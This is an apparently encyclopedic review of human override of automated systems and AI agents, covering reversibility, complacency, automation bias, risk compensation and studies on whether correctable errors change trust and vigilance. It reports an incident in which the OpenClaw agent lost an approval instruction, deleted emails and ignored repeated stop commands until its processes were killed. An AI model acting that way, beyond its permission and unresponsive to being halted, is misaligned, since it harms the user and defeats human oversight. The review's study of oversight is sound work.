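# Human override of autonomous systems and the belief that errors can be corrected

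## What counts as human control, and when is an error correctable?

Human override is a person's act of stopping, replacing or reversing what an automated system does or decides. Pilots can disconnect an autopilot, plant operators can shut down a process, and a caseworker can set aside a benefit decision made by a computer. Engineers and psychologists have studied human override for decades, often in aviation and industrial plants. The subject now also covers autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person directing each step. A recent example is the AI agent, an AI model that acts through tools, such as by running commands, editing files or sending messages. People who hand work to an autonomous system often take comfort in believing that somebody can correct its mistakes. Whether a mistake can be corrected depends on what kind it is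 and how soon someone notices it.

Suppose an office manager connects an AI agent to her mailbox and tells it to tidy up. Within a minute, the agent archives two hundred messages, deletes sixty more and emails a supplier to accept a delivery date. Most of this is fine, but one archived message was an unpaid invoice, one deleted message held the only copy of a signed contract, and the delivery date falls in a week when the office is shut.

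### When a correction can come, and from whom

If the agent had shown the manager a plan and waited for her approval, she would have had to read it, but she could have struck out every item she recognised as wrong. While the agent was working, she could have interrupted it, which would have stopped any further mistakes but left the earlier ones in place. Once the minute is over, she can only try to repair the three mistakes. She can move the invoice back with a click, but she can recover the contract only if the mail service keeps deleted messages. She can write to the supplier again, but he has read the first reply and may have booked a lorry.

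In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose classifying the actions of AI agents by how far people can undo them. They set three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever wants to restore it must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The misfiled invoice meets all three requirements. The contract fails the first if no copy exists, and the second if a copy exists but only the mail provider can reach it. The reply fails the third, and no backup can fix that. The manager can compensate for the reply by apologising and proposing another date, but she has to accept whatever difference is left.

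Exact restoration can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi point out that putting back a saved copy of a file can erase what a colleague has done in the meantime. Similarly, if the manager reset her whole mailbox to its state of the evening before, she would lose the morning's mail along with the agent's mistakes. Reversibility therefore depends on whether someone can restore the earlier state and what they would have to give up to do so, and an agent's actions can vary widely in reversibility even within one errand.

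So far the manager has done all the correcting, but the system may do some of it. An agent can compare its deletions with a list of messages to keep, find the contract among them and fetch it back, or it can store a rule that prevents the same mistake next month. Both count as self-correction, but only the first recovers the contract. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise their work while it is under way, separates an agent's epistemic state (its context, beliefs and accumulated information) from the state of the world that its actions have changed. Software can always roll back the epistemic state by cutting the context short, but it can roll back the world only in part, depending on the action. An agent may therefore be unable to recover the contract even after it drops the false assumption that the contract was obsolete.

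A third party may also step in, such as the provider's support desk or the company's technicians for a mailbox, or an appeal body or court for a decision about a person's loan or benefit. These parties can have powers that the operator lacks, but they usually act late, and generally only after someone has noticed the error and brought it to them.

### The steps of a correction

Every correction by a human being runs through the same steps.

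1. Someone notices that something may be wrong. A misfiled invoice gives no sign of itself until the supplier sends a reminder.
2. That person judges it correctly. The manager may see sixty deletions and still have to work out which one matters.
3. She has the authority to act, which covers both the permission of her organisation and a control that works. A junior colleague who sees the deletions on a shared screen may have neither.
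4. She acts in time.
5. Something remains that her action can still change.

A correction fails if any one step fails, so when several steps are uncertain, the whole correction is less likely to succeed than any single step. Time should be listed separately because the agent works much faster than the manager can read.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reaches a similar result by starting from the person. It considers an overseer effective when she has causal power (she can take an action that averts the risk), epistemic access (she knows that the risk is imminent and which action would help), self-control (she is in charge of her own actions) and fitting intentions (she wants to avert the risk). The first two conditions largely overlap with the steps above. The other two cover further causes of failure, since an overseer who is tired or whose employer rewards quick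 approvals can have all the necessary controls and information and still let the error pass. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of jobs and interfaces, concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, and suggests that more satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely. The case for the four conditions rests on their plausibility rather than on an experiment. They concern whether oversight works, while theories of meaningful human control also address whether it gives a fair basis for holding people responsible.

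### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and may intervene. People who set up an agent can easily believe that it will wait for their approval when their role is closer to watching and intervening.

Something like the mailbox example happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on a Mac mini. According to posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". Her inbox was so large that the session outgrew the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. The software then compressed the earlier text to make room, which is called compaction,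 and dropped her instruction. The agent began deleting emails. At 6:00 PM she asked it what was going on, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

Yue got through most of the steps quickly. She noticed the problem within minutes, judged it correctly and owned both the account and the machine, but she had no stop control that worked from where she stood. The approval requirement she was counting on was only a sentence in the model's context, and once that sentence was gone, nothing blocked the delete commands. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent's output then included an apology and a statement that it had written a hard rule into its memory to show the plan and get explicit approval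 before executing. This limited self-correction may protect the next mailbox, but it doesn't restore any messages, and a rule that exists only as text for the model to follow could fail as the first one did.

The accounts differ on the damage. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central wrote of hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete them. All three accounts trace back to Yue's own posts, so the episode illustrates how a correction can fail but not how often. Yue wrote that she "got overconfident" because the workflow had been working on a small test inbox for weeks.

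### Levels of automation

Long before AI agents, engineers had a finer scale than "in" and "on" the loop. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater machines, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described ten levels from full manual control to full automation. In the version researchers now usually cite, the computer at level five carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. At level seven it acts and then informs the person. At higher levels the person learns less and less about what it did, and at level ten it acts without regard to the person. The middle levels roughly match the moments of correction, with approval at level five, a short window for stopping the action at level six, and only repair to count on from level seven up.

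A single ladder of automation levels fits the mailbox agent badly, because the agent does several jobs at once. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that can each be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The manager might let the agent read, sort and archive mail on its own, but require her approval for deletions and outgoing mail. A level sets who may act and when, but it doesn't ensure that she will be able to do the part left to her, and Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work.

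### What automation leaves to people

The classic statement of the difficulty is an older paper, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Writing about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge began with designers who think human operators are unreliable and therefore automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. They must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both monitoring and taking over.

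Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators do not monitor well what has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem arises when the computer has the job because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. The operator then has what she called "an impossible task", because no person can check in real time that the computer is deciding correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

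Taking over is no easier, because manual skill fades without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. Operators also need time to build a picture of the plant's current state, which is why manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Someone who has only been watching must act on a much less complete picture. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Automatic control can even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to save the process. Bainbridge saw no role for the operator in failures that unfold within seconds. She held that such a system needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build it if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

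Her paper draws on other people's experiments and on industrial practice, and reports no test of its own. The half-hour figure applies to displays on which hardly anything happens, so it may not hold for someone reading the varied output of an AI agent. Later sources support the general point. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on operators who have lost touch with what their system is doing, cites several studies in which people could not sustain attention efficiently over hours. The human factors design standard of the FAA, the US aviation authority, requires designers to give users an active role at every level of automation, on the grounds that nobody can stay aware of a system's state passively.

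Psychologists use the term complacency for checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring people's disposition to complacency, finds broad agreement on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some proper rate, and performs worse as a result. Checking rarely is therefore not always a mistake. The manager can sensibly check one archived newsletter in fifty, but checking permanent deletions that rarely would be rash. The third element makes complacency harder to study, because a person who checks far too rarely but is lucky does not show up as complacent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concludes that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's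 attention, as they do for most people who delegate their mail.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. Mosier and colleagues define the term more broadly to include two kinds of error, and *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes their definition in a study of automated hiring advice. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the manager overlooks the invoice because the agent raised no query. In an error of commission, she follows a wrong recommendation, as when the agent labels the contract an old duplicate and she approves the deletion even though the subject line reads "signed original". Errors of commission concern how she judges the advice in front of her, unlike complacency, which concerns how often she looks.

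People may behave as though someone can always correct an autonomous system's errors. Believed correctability is how far they think a person or the system can correct those errors. Actual correctability is how far anyone can notice, stop or repair them before they do lasting harm. People can overestimate or underestimate actual correctability. One manager may see an undo button and assume that it covers sent mail, while another may not know that her provider keeps deleted messages for a month. If the first manager relies on the button and so approves plans unread and leaves the agent running while she is at lunch, she is less likely to notice errors and act in time, and the button is useless unless she does both. If the button does everything she thinks it does, she has only saved herself some work. The question is whether believing that errors can be corrected changes how risky a system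 seems, how closely people watch it and how well they step in, and whether it does so even when the belief is false.

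## Does a system seem less risky when its errors can be corrected?

Suppose the office manager thinks her agent has a one-in-twenty chance of making a serious mistake in a batch of mail, which would cost her £1,000. If nobody can correct the mistake, her expected loss is £50 a batch. If she believes she would catch and fully repair nine such mistakes in ten, it falls to £5. The expected loss is pL(1 − cr), where p is the chance of a mistake, L is the harm it does if uncorrected, c is the chance that someone corrects it in time, and r is the share of the harm that the correction removes. She is right to see less risk in a system whose errors she can correct, as long as her estimates of c and r are roughly right. If she would actually catch only three in ten, the expected loss is £35, seven times her estimate.

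Psychologists can test whether people's reactions follow c and r, or whether having some control, of whatever quality, is enough. They have measured perceived risk, trust and willingness to use a system. Perceived risk is how likely and how bad a person expects harm to be. Trust involves a readiness to rely on someone or something. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of it as the intention to accept vulnerability because one expects good intentions or behaviour from another. Willingness to use a system is a choice, and it depends on benefits as well as dangers. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) sets out a simple model in which a person's readiness to take a risk equals the perceived benefit minus the perceived risk, with the risk weighted by how much that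 person minds it. On this model, the manager might hand over more mail because the agent now seems safer to her, or because she likes having the last word, even if she thinks the agent is as dangerous as before.

### Control and dread

Risk researchers have long linked a lack of control with fear, usually citing Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). In these studies, people rate hazards on scales such as how new, deadly and controllable they are. The hazards they rate as uncontrollable also tend to be the ones they rate as catastrophic, fatal and dreadful, and researchers treat these qualities as a single dimension called dread risk.

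In August 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 people in the United States online and repeated a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, using the same 30 activities and technologies. The ranking of the hazards had hardly changed in 35 years. But dread had more influence than in the original study, and uncontrollability contributed more to dread.

This is only indirect evidence about correctable errors. On the control scale, participants rated how far someone exposed to a hazard could avoid death or serious injury by personal skill or diligence. None of the nine scales measured whether anyone could undo the harm afterwards. The evidence is also correlational, since nobody gave participants more control over a hazard and then checked whether it frightened them less. Control alone doesn't determine perceived risk either. Participants gave motorcycles a mean risk rating of 48 and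 commercial aviation 34, although a rider can do far more to avoid a crash than an airline passenger can.

Experiments on the illusion of control give people control, or something that looks like it. Langer reported in 1975 that people who had picked their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people who had been given one. Many psychologists took this to mean that choosing a ticket makes people feel more likely to win, even when every ticket has the same chance. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2020) dispute that interpretation in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*. Langer's tickets carried pictures of football players, letters or symbols, so people may have liked the one they picked. They may also have expected to regret giving it up if it won.

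Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, participants received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from one to six. Those who chose their number bet 21 cents on average, and so did those who got a number from the computer. Another experiment varied whether choosing could improve the odds. When every number had a 35% chance of winning, both groups bet 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, those who chose bet 25 cents and the others bet 20. In a few experiments, participants who chose gave higher estimates of their chance of winning. The difference was about three and a half percentage points in a lottery with three boxes, but it came from a minority who thought some boxes were luckier than others. In two further experiments, 33% and 26% of the participants who gave their estimates before they had a box already thought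 some boxes were luckier.

So a choice that makes no difference seems to do little for people who know it makes no difference. The experimenters told most of these lottery players that the options were equal, but nobody has told the manager that her undo button doesn't work on sent mail. If the button makes her feel safer, the more likely cause is a belief she already had about what undo buttons do. That would make false confidence in correction easier to fix than a deep-seated illusion, because someone could simply tell her what the button covers.

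### A small say over an algorithm

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) studied a situation closer to overriding a machine than picking a lottery number is. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it forecasts better than they do, and it is especially strong after they have seen the algorithm err. The researchers suspected that people object to being unable to step in when they think the algorithm is wrong.

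In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentiles of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. Most participants could choose to use a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own. They knew that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their official forecasts were within 5 percentiles on average, $1 less for each further 5 percentiles of error, and nothing if the average error was above 25.

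The groups differed in how much of the model's output they could change if they chose to use it. In the second experiment, which moved online, participants estimated how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The model's estimates were off by 4.3 ranks on average. The third experiment returned to test scores and varied how much participants could adjust the model's estimates.

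| Experiment | What participants could change | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1: test scores, 288 people | Nothing | 32% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| 2: airline passengers, 1,040 people | Nothing | 47% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 5 ranks | 75% |
| | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 77% |
| 3: test scores, 816 people | Nothing | 47% |
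| | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

The last three rows matter most here. Someone who may move a forecast by two percentiles can reduce its error by at most two percentiles, and the typical error was 17.5. Raising the limit to ten allows a correction five times as large, but it had no detectable effect on how many people chose the model. If participants had been responding to r in the expected-loss formula, the higher limit would have mattered a good deal to them. They seem instead to have responded to whether they could adjust the forecast at all.

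However, Dietvorst and colleagues could not rule out that participants were slightly sensitive to the limit on their adjustments, and they tested no limits below 2 percentiles or above 10. Participants who could move forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 5 on average, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by 1.33. A tight limit may have felt like a small loss to people who planned only small changes.

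Even so, the near-indifference is a reason to doubt that acceptance shows an override is good enough. A feeble override would put off people who weighed how much they could correct, and the designer would have to offer a better one. But if people mostly want some say, they will accept a feeble override just as readily, and the designer can learn almost nothing from their acceptance about whether the override works.

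On the whole, the weak override helped in these experiments. The groups who could adjust test-score forecasts made smaller errors than the group who could not, because more of them used the model, which forecast better than they did. Their own changes often made its forecasts worse. In the airline task, people who could overrule ten forecasts by any amount did no better than people who could change nothing, partly because some of them strayed a long way from the model. The corrections mostly did harm, but less than the good that came from accepting the model. The risk is different with an agent that deletes contracts, because a token override could persuade people to accept actions they cannot undo.

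In the first three experiments, the option to adjust did not appear to make the model seem more accurate. Participants estimated the model's average error and rated their confidence in it, and neither measure differed notably between the groups. In the first experiment, the option more than doubled the share of participants who chose the model, without clearly changing how error-prone they thought it was. Participants gave these ratings after making all their forecasts, so the ratings may have missed an earlier difference, but they are the closest the study comes to measuring perceived risk.

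Using an adjustable model did change opinions in a fourth experiment, with 818 people. For ten forecasts, some participants had to follow the model, some could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, and some could use it however they liked. Those who could adjust it were more satisfied afterwards. They also lost less satisfaction and confidence when they learned how far off they had been, although the group that had to follow the model had, if anything, done slightly better. People who had been able to adjust the model now had more confidence in its forecasts than in their own, while the others had more confidence in their own. When everyone then chose a method for ten more forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to follow it without changes, compared with 12% of those who had not.

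### Controls that do nothing

Unlike the two-percentile adjustment, some controls have no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, tested such controls for social media feeds in an interview study and an online study. One slider appeared to set the popularity of the posts but put the feed in random order. Viewers were more satisfied with their feed when a control was present, whether it worked or not. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often held themselves responsible. This makes a control that doesn't work harder to detect, because its failures look like the user's own mistakes. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), which reviews sham features in software, also describes a study in which illusory feed controls increased people's sense of control and their trust.

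The effect looks much smaller in a later experiment that Vaccaro helped to run. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a sham slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The estimated gain in satisfaction from having a setting was about 0.13 points, compared with about one point on a seven-point scale from the sham slider in the original study. A follow-up with 123 regular Twitter users, closer to the original design, also found a small effect.

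Only 28% of the people given a sham slider used it, and they accounted for whatever effect it had. Using it raised the estimated probability of a high score for feeling in control from 8% to 12%. People who left the slider alone showed little sign of feeling more in control than people who had no slider. If that holds elsewhere, an emergency stop that nobody has ever pressed may reassure people less than designers suppose. But the experiment tested a feed, where nobody had anything to lose, so it is weak evidence about an agent with access to someone's mail. A person with something to lose might well be reassured by a stop button even if they hope never to use it.

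Hsu and colleagues weaken the case that a fake control reassures people as much as a real one does. Their work doesn't undermine the forecasting result, because participants in that study could actually change the forecasts, if only slightly, and most of those who chose the model did so.

### Machines that learn from their mistakes

In all these studies, a person made any corrections. People seem to doubt that a machine can correct its own errors. In experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015 and summarise in the later paper, participants thought algorithms were better than humans at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but worse at learning from mistakes, improving with practice and noticing exceptions. They were also less tolerant of an algorithm's mistakes than of a human's, even when the human's were larger.

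These findings are consistent with each other. If a machine cannot learn, any mistake it makes suggests that it will make similar ones, whereas a person might not repeat a mistake. On that reasoning, people should forgive an algorithm more readily once they believe it learns. The adjustment experiments do not test this, because their statistical model stayed the same throughout.

Believing that a system learns should affect perceived risk differently from believing that someone can repair its mistakes. Learning lowers p, the chance of another mistake, but doesn't change c or r. Someone who hears that an agent "corrects itself" can easily assume that it will both repair its last mistake and avoid the next one.

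People may also see improvement where there is none. Freel and colleagues asked 364 people to work through 14 images with an AI classifier, either as a military operator looking for security risks or as a moderator looking for content harmful to children. For most of them, the classifier raised one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. Its accuracy was the same in each group, yet trust depended on when the mistake came and how severe it was. The researchers warn that a designer could raise trust by arranging for a sequence to end well. An early mistake followed by thirteen correct answers may look like a fault that somebody has fixed. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment did not vary whether anyone could correct the classifier, but it would apply to any agent that happens to make a mistake early and then performs well.

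### The email that nobody could recall

A small study of an AI agent suggests that people notice when a mistake could not be corrected. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 students carry out five tasks with OpenClaw, the agent involved in the Summer Yue inbox incident. The agent looked up a tuition deadline in a folder of documents, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared three internship offers, planned a two-day schedule, and checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5 on seven points, including how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

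Trust was lowest for the email, averaging 3.10 against 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks, and the wish for approval was highest, averaging 4.65 against 2.40 to 2.85. The researchers had classed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, because an error could mean handing in the wrong file for a grade. Yet trust in the agent on that task averaged 3.80, and the wish for approval was the lowest of any task. The students could look at the agent's answer before they submitted anything, but the email had already been sent.

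All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One acknowledged telling the agent to send the message once it was written, but still thought it should have been held for a person to review. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where a person accepts that the agent did the job well enough but regrets that it acted without a final check. They suggest that people withdraw trust when an action cannot be undone and reaches someone else, and that high stakes alone do not have this effect.

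The evidence for that is thin, as they partly acknowledge. All 20 participants studied computer science at one university, and each rating came from a single question. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. The email went to a test account. This version of OpenClaw sent messages without showing them first, so the students were reacting partly to one product's design. The email task also got the lowest success rating, 3.70 against 4.80 for the assignment check, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result.

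Reversibility is also a shaky explanation because the study's task list marks both the assignment check and the email as irreversible. The two tasks differ more clearly in the agent's role, since it gave advice on the assignment but took action with the email. Eight students were surprised to find that the agent had written a schedule file to their folder, which they could easily delete. They seem to have disliked the agent acting without telling them, beyond any worry about undoing what it did. Stakes may also matter, since severity affected trust among people who worked with Freel and colleagues' image classifier.

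Both the students and the forecasters reacted to whether they had any say at all. Their results are therefore compatible, even though the students cared a great deal about an email they could not take back and the forecasters hardly cared how much they could correct. No student saw a hurried preview or one that left out the recipient, so nobody knows whether a token check would have satisfied them as a correction of two percentiles satisfied the forecasters.

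### Seeming safer and being used more

The studies measured different outcomes, and few of them measured perceived risk.

| Study | What varied | What people reported or did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox-Glassman and Weber | How controllable 30 hazards seemed | Ratings of risk, benefit and dread | Perceived risk |
| Klusowski and colleagues | Choosing or receiving an option | Bets, expected winnings or enjoyment | Optimism about an outcome |
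| Dietvorst and colleagues | How far people could adjust a model | Choice of method, satisfaction, confidence, estimated error | Mainly willingness to use |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Working, sham or no feed control | Satisfaction with the feed | None of the three |
| Hsu and colleagues | Working, sham or no feed control | Satisfaction and sense of control | None of the three |
| Freel and colleagues | Timing and severity of a mistake | Ratings of trust | Trust |
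| Pochampally and colleagues | Kind of task given to an agent | Ratings of trust and wish for approval | Trust |

There is good evidence that people are more willing to use a system when they can correct it, at least for forecasts. The evidence that being able to correct a system makes it seem less dangerous is much weaker. The only study that measured perceived risk on a proper scale was about hazards in general, and although many forecasters chose the adjustable model, they did not think it was noticeably more accurate.

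People can also recognize a system's risks and still be willing to use it. After the OpenClaw sessions, 18 of the 20 students called the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and none of them ruled out using it. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks.

The manager's willingness to use the agent may matter more than how risky it feels to her. Suppose the undo button persuades her to give the agent ten batches of mail a week instead of one. She still believes, correctly, that one batch in twenty will contain a serious mistake. She expects to repair nine in ten of these mistakes and lose £50 a week, but if she repairs only three in ten, she will lose £350 a week.

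## Do people watch less closely when they expect mistakes to be fixed?

The manager can expect to fix nine in ten mistakes only if she keeps reading what the agent has done, and the undo button might make her read less carefully.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this question, though one would be fairly simple. Researchers would give two groups the same imperfect machine, tell only one group that they could reverse its errors, and record how closely each group watched it. Without such an experiment, any answer is an inference from how people behave in related situations, such as when they have a safety device, a dependable machine or a colleague who is also checking.

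### What close watching is worth

In principle, believing that mistakes can be fixed could lead the manager to read more closely or less closely. On the earlier figures, she loses £5 a batch on average if she catches and repairs nine in ten serious mistakes, and £35 if she repairs only three in ten. If close reading makes that difference, it is worth £30 a batch. Reading afterwards saves her money only if she can repair the mistakes she finds, so a working undo button is a reason to read more closely.

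That changes if she expects someone else to correct the mistakes she misses. Suppose she believes the company's technicians find and reverse four in five of them. Her expected loss is then £7 a batch if she reads carelessly and £1 if she reads closely, so close reading saves only £6. She may reasonably decide to spend her time on something else. But if the technicians check nothing, reading carelessly costs £30 a batch more than reading closely.

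An undo button that works for a month also lets her put off the reading until Friday. The delay probably does little harm with the misfiled invoice, but the supplier may have booked his lorry by then.

### Risk compensation

Economists use the term risk compensation for the tendency of people who feel better protected to take more risks. The best-known study is Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), which examined US rules requiring seat belts and other safety equipment in new cars. A belt makes a crash less dangerous for the driver, who may then take more risks to arrive sooner. Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset the benefit of the rules almost completely. He found that the rules saved some car occupants' lives, but that more pedestrians were killed and more accidents injured people or damaged property.

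Later research has generally found a smaller offset, or none. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared US states that introduced seat-belt laws at different times. It found that greater belt use reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered other people more.

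A partial offset would still leave the manager better off. If the undo button cuts her expected loss from £50 a batch to £5, and she then relaxes until she catches only six mistakes in ten, her expected loss rises to £20 and she keeps two-thirds of the benefit.

The comparison with seat belts needs care for two reasons. First, inattention does more damage to correction than to a seat belt, because an undo button does nothing until someone notices a mistake, while a belt protects a driver who isn't thinking about it. Second, the seat-belt studies concern protection that works. If the manager relaxes because she wrongly thinks she can recall sent mail, she has no protection to make up for her carelessness, so even a small drop in attention leaves her worse off.

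### A steady machine and a busy operator

Laboratory work on complacency comes closer to the manager's situation because it measures how well people supervise a machine. In the classic experiment, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people did flight-like tasks by hand while monitoring an automated system that handled another task. The researchers varied how reliable the automation was and whether its reliability stayed constant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency was greatest when reliability was high and constant. When people had nothing to do except monitor, reliability made no difference to how well they monitored.

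Doubting the machine helps people catch its failures, but perhaps not enough. The same review describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, yet still fewer than people doing the task manually. If the manager knows that her agent makes mistakes, she might watch it more closely than she would a better one and still miss things she would have seen if she had sorted the mail herself.

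These experiments changed how often the machine went wrong, which is p in the expected-loss formula, but not whether anyone could repair its errors. Operators cannot always tell an agent that rarely errs from one that repairs its errors. If an agent mislabels a message and corrects the label before the manager opens her inbox, she sees the same inbox as if the agent had made no mistake. After some weeks of this, she may come to treat the agent as highly reliable, even for actions it cannot undo, such as sending mail.

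People watch automation more closely when they sense danger. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 drivers in a simulator with a car that could drive itself on a motorway. The drivers could watch videos on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. The first drive was sunny and the automation worked well. On the second, it rained heavily, the car sometimes drifted slightly towards the lane marking, and the drivers believed that half their pay depended on how they drove. They trusted the car less in the rain, monitored it more and took over more often. The risky drive always came second, so practice may have affected the comparison, but one would expect practice with a dependable car to make people watch it less.

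On a third drive, the car swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time. Ebinger and colleagues expected monitoring to rise at once and then decline slowly as the drivers revised their understanding of what the car could do. It did rise at once, but it fell as soon as the swerving stopped. Trust recovered more gradually, so for a while the drivers seem to have trusted the car less than before without watching it more. Nobody had told them that the fault was fixed, but the car's return to normal driving was apparently enough for them to go back to their videos.

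For *Understanding Is Key* (2018), Balfe, Sharples and Wilson watched experienced railway signallers at four British signalling centres for 90 minutes. A system called Automated Route Setting chose and set the trains' routes and decided the order of late trains. Signallers rarely turned it off, but they often disabled it on one section of track or set a route before it could.

During a pilot for the study, the researchers noticed five levels of watching. At the most intent level, signallers sat up with a hand on the trackball and stared at one part of the screen, which was very common while they waited for the right moment to intervene. That fits the idea that people watch closely when the correction depends on them. Still, signallers behaved quite differently from one another even in very similar workstation conditions. Balfe and colleagues found that understanding the automation was the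 strongest element of trust, whereas laboratory studies had emphasised its reliability and competence. The system did not show which route it would set next, so signallers had to know it well to judge when to step in. The study cannot separate the effect of having an override from the effects of training and experience, because every signaller had all three.

### When somebody else is checking

People may also watch less closely because they think another person or a machine is already watching. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task as part of a team than they would alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether this happens when the teammate is a robot.

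The 42 participants, all students, searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each board a person looked at and for how long. Some participants worked alone. The others believed that an industrial robot had already inspected the boards and put a red mark on every defect it found. The robot only acted out an inspection, and the researchers placed the marks. The pictures were split into four blocks of 80, and each block contained 24 defects. The marks were perfect in the first three blocks, but five defects in the last block were unmarked.

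People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, compared with 3.3 for people working after the robot. Yet both groups uncovered about the same share of the boards, between 87.5% and 92%, and spent about the same time on them. Both also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people in the robot group kept routinely moving the mouse over each board but thought less about what it revealed.

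Other research also suggests that people can look at information without paying attention to it. In an earlier experiment that they cite, people opened the information they needed to detect an automated assistant's error, but missed the error and afterwards had no idea what the information had been. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed errors had looked less at the automated task. But it also describes two attempts to cure complacency by moving that task to the centre of the screen, and both failed. A record that the manager opened every message before approving its deletion is therefore little help to an employer who wants to know whether she paid attention.

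The circuit-board result is weaker than it may seem. The reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and the same test statistic would give roughly .07 on a two-sided test, although the researchers did predict the direction in advance. The missed defects also have another possible explanation. The robot group had seen no unmarked defects in 240 pictures, whereas people working alone had been finding defects throughout. Searchers tend to miss things that rarely turn up, an effect well known from baggage screening and mammography. Participants might have missed the last five defects because they had got used to unmarked areas being clean, whatever they thought about sharing the work.

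The robot's check also came first, whereas someone who expects a mistake to be fixed is counting on a later check. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested the effect of expecting a later check by a human partner. Sixty people looked for the letter E in noisy images made to resemble mammograms. Some worked alone, some believed that a second inspector would check the same images after them, and some believed that they were the second inspector. Nobody saw a partner's marks.

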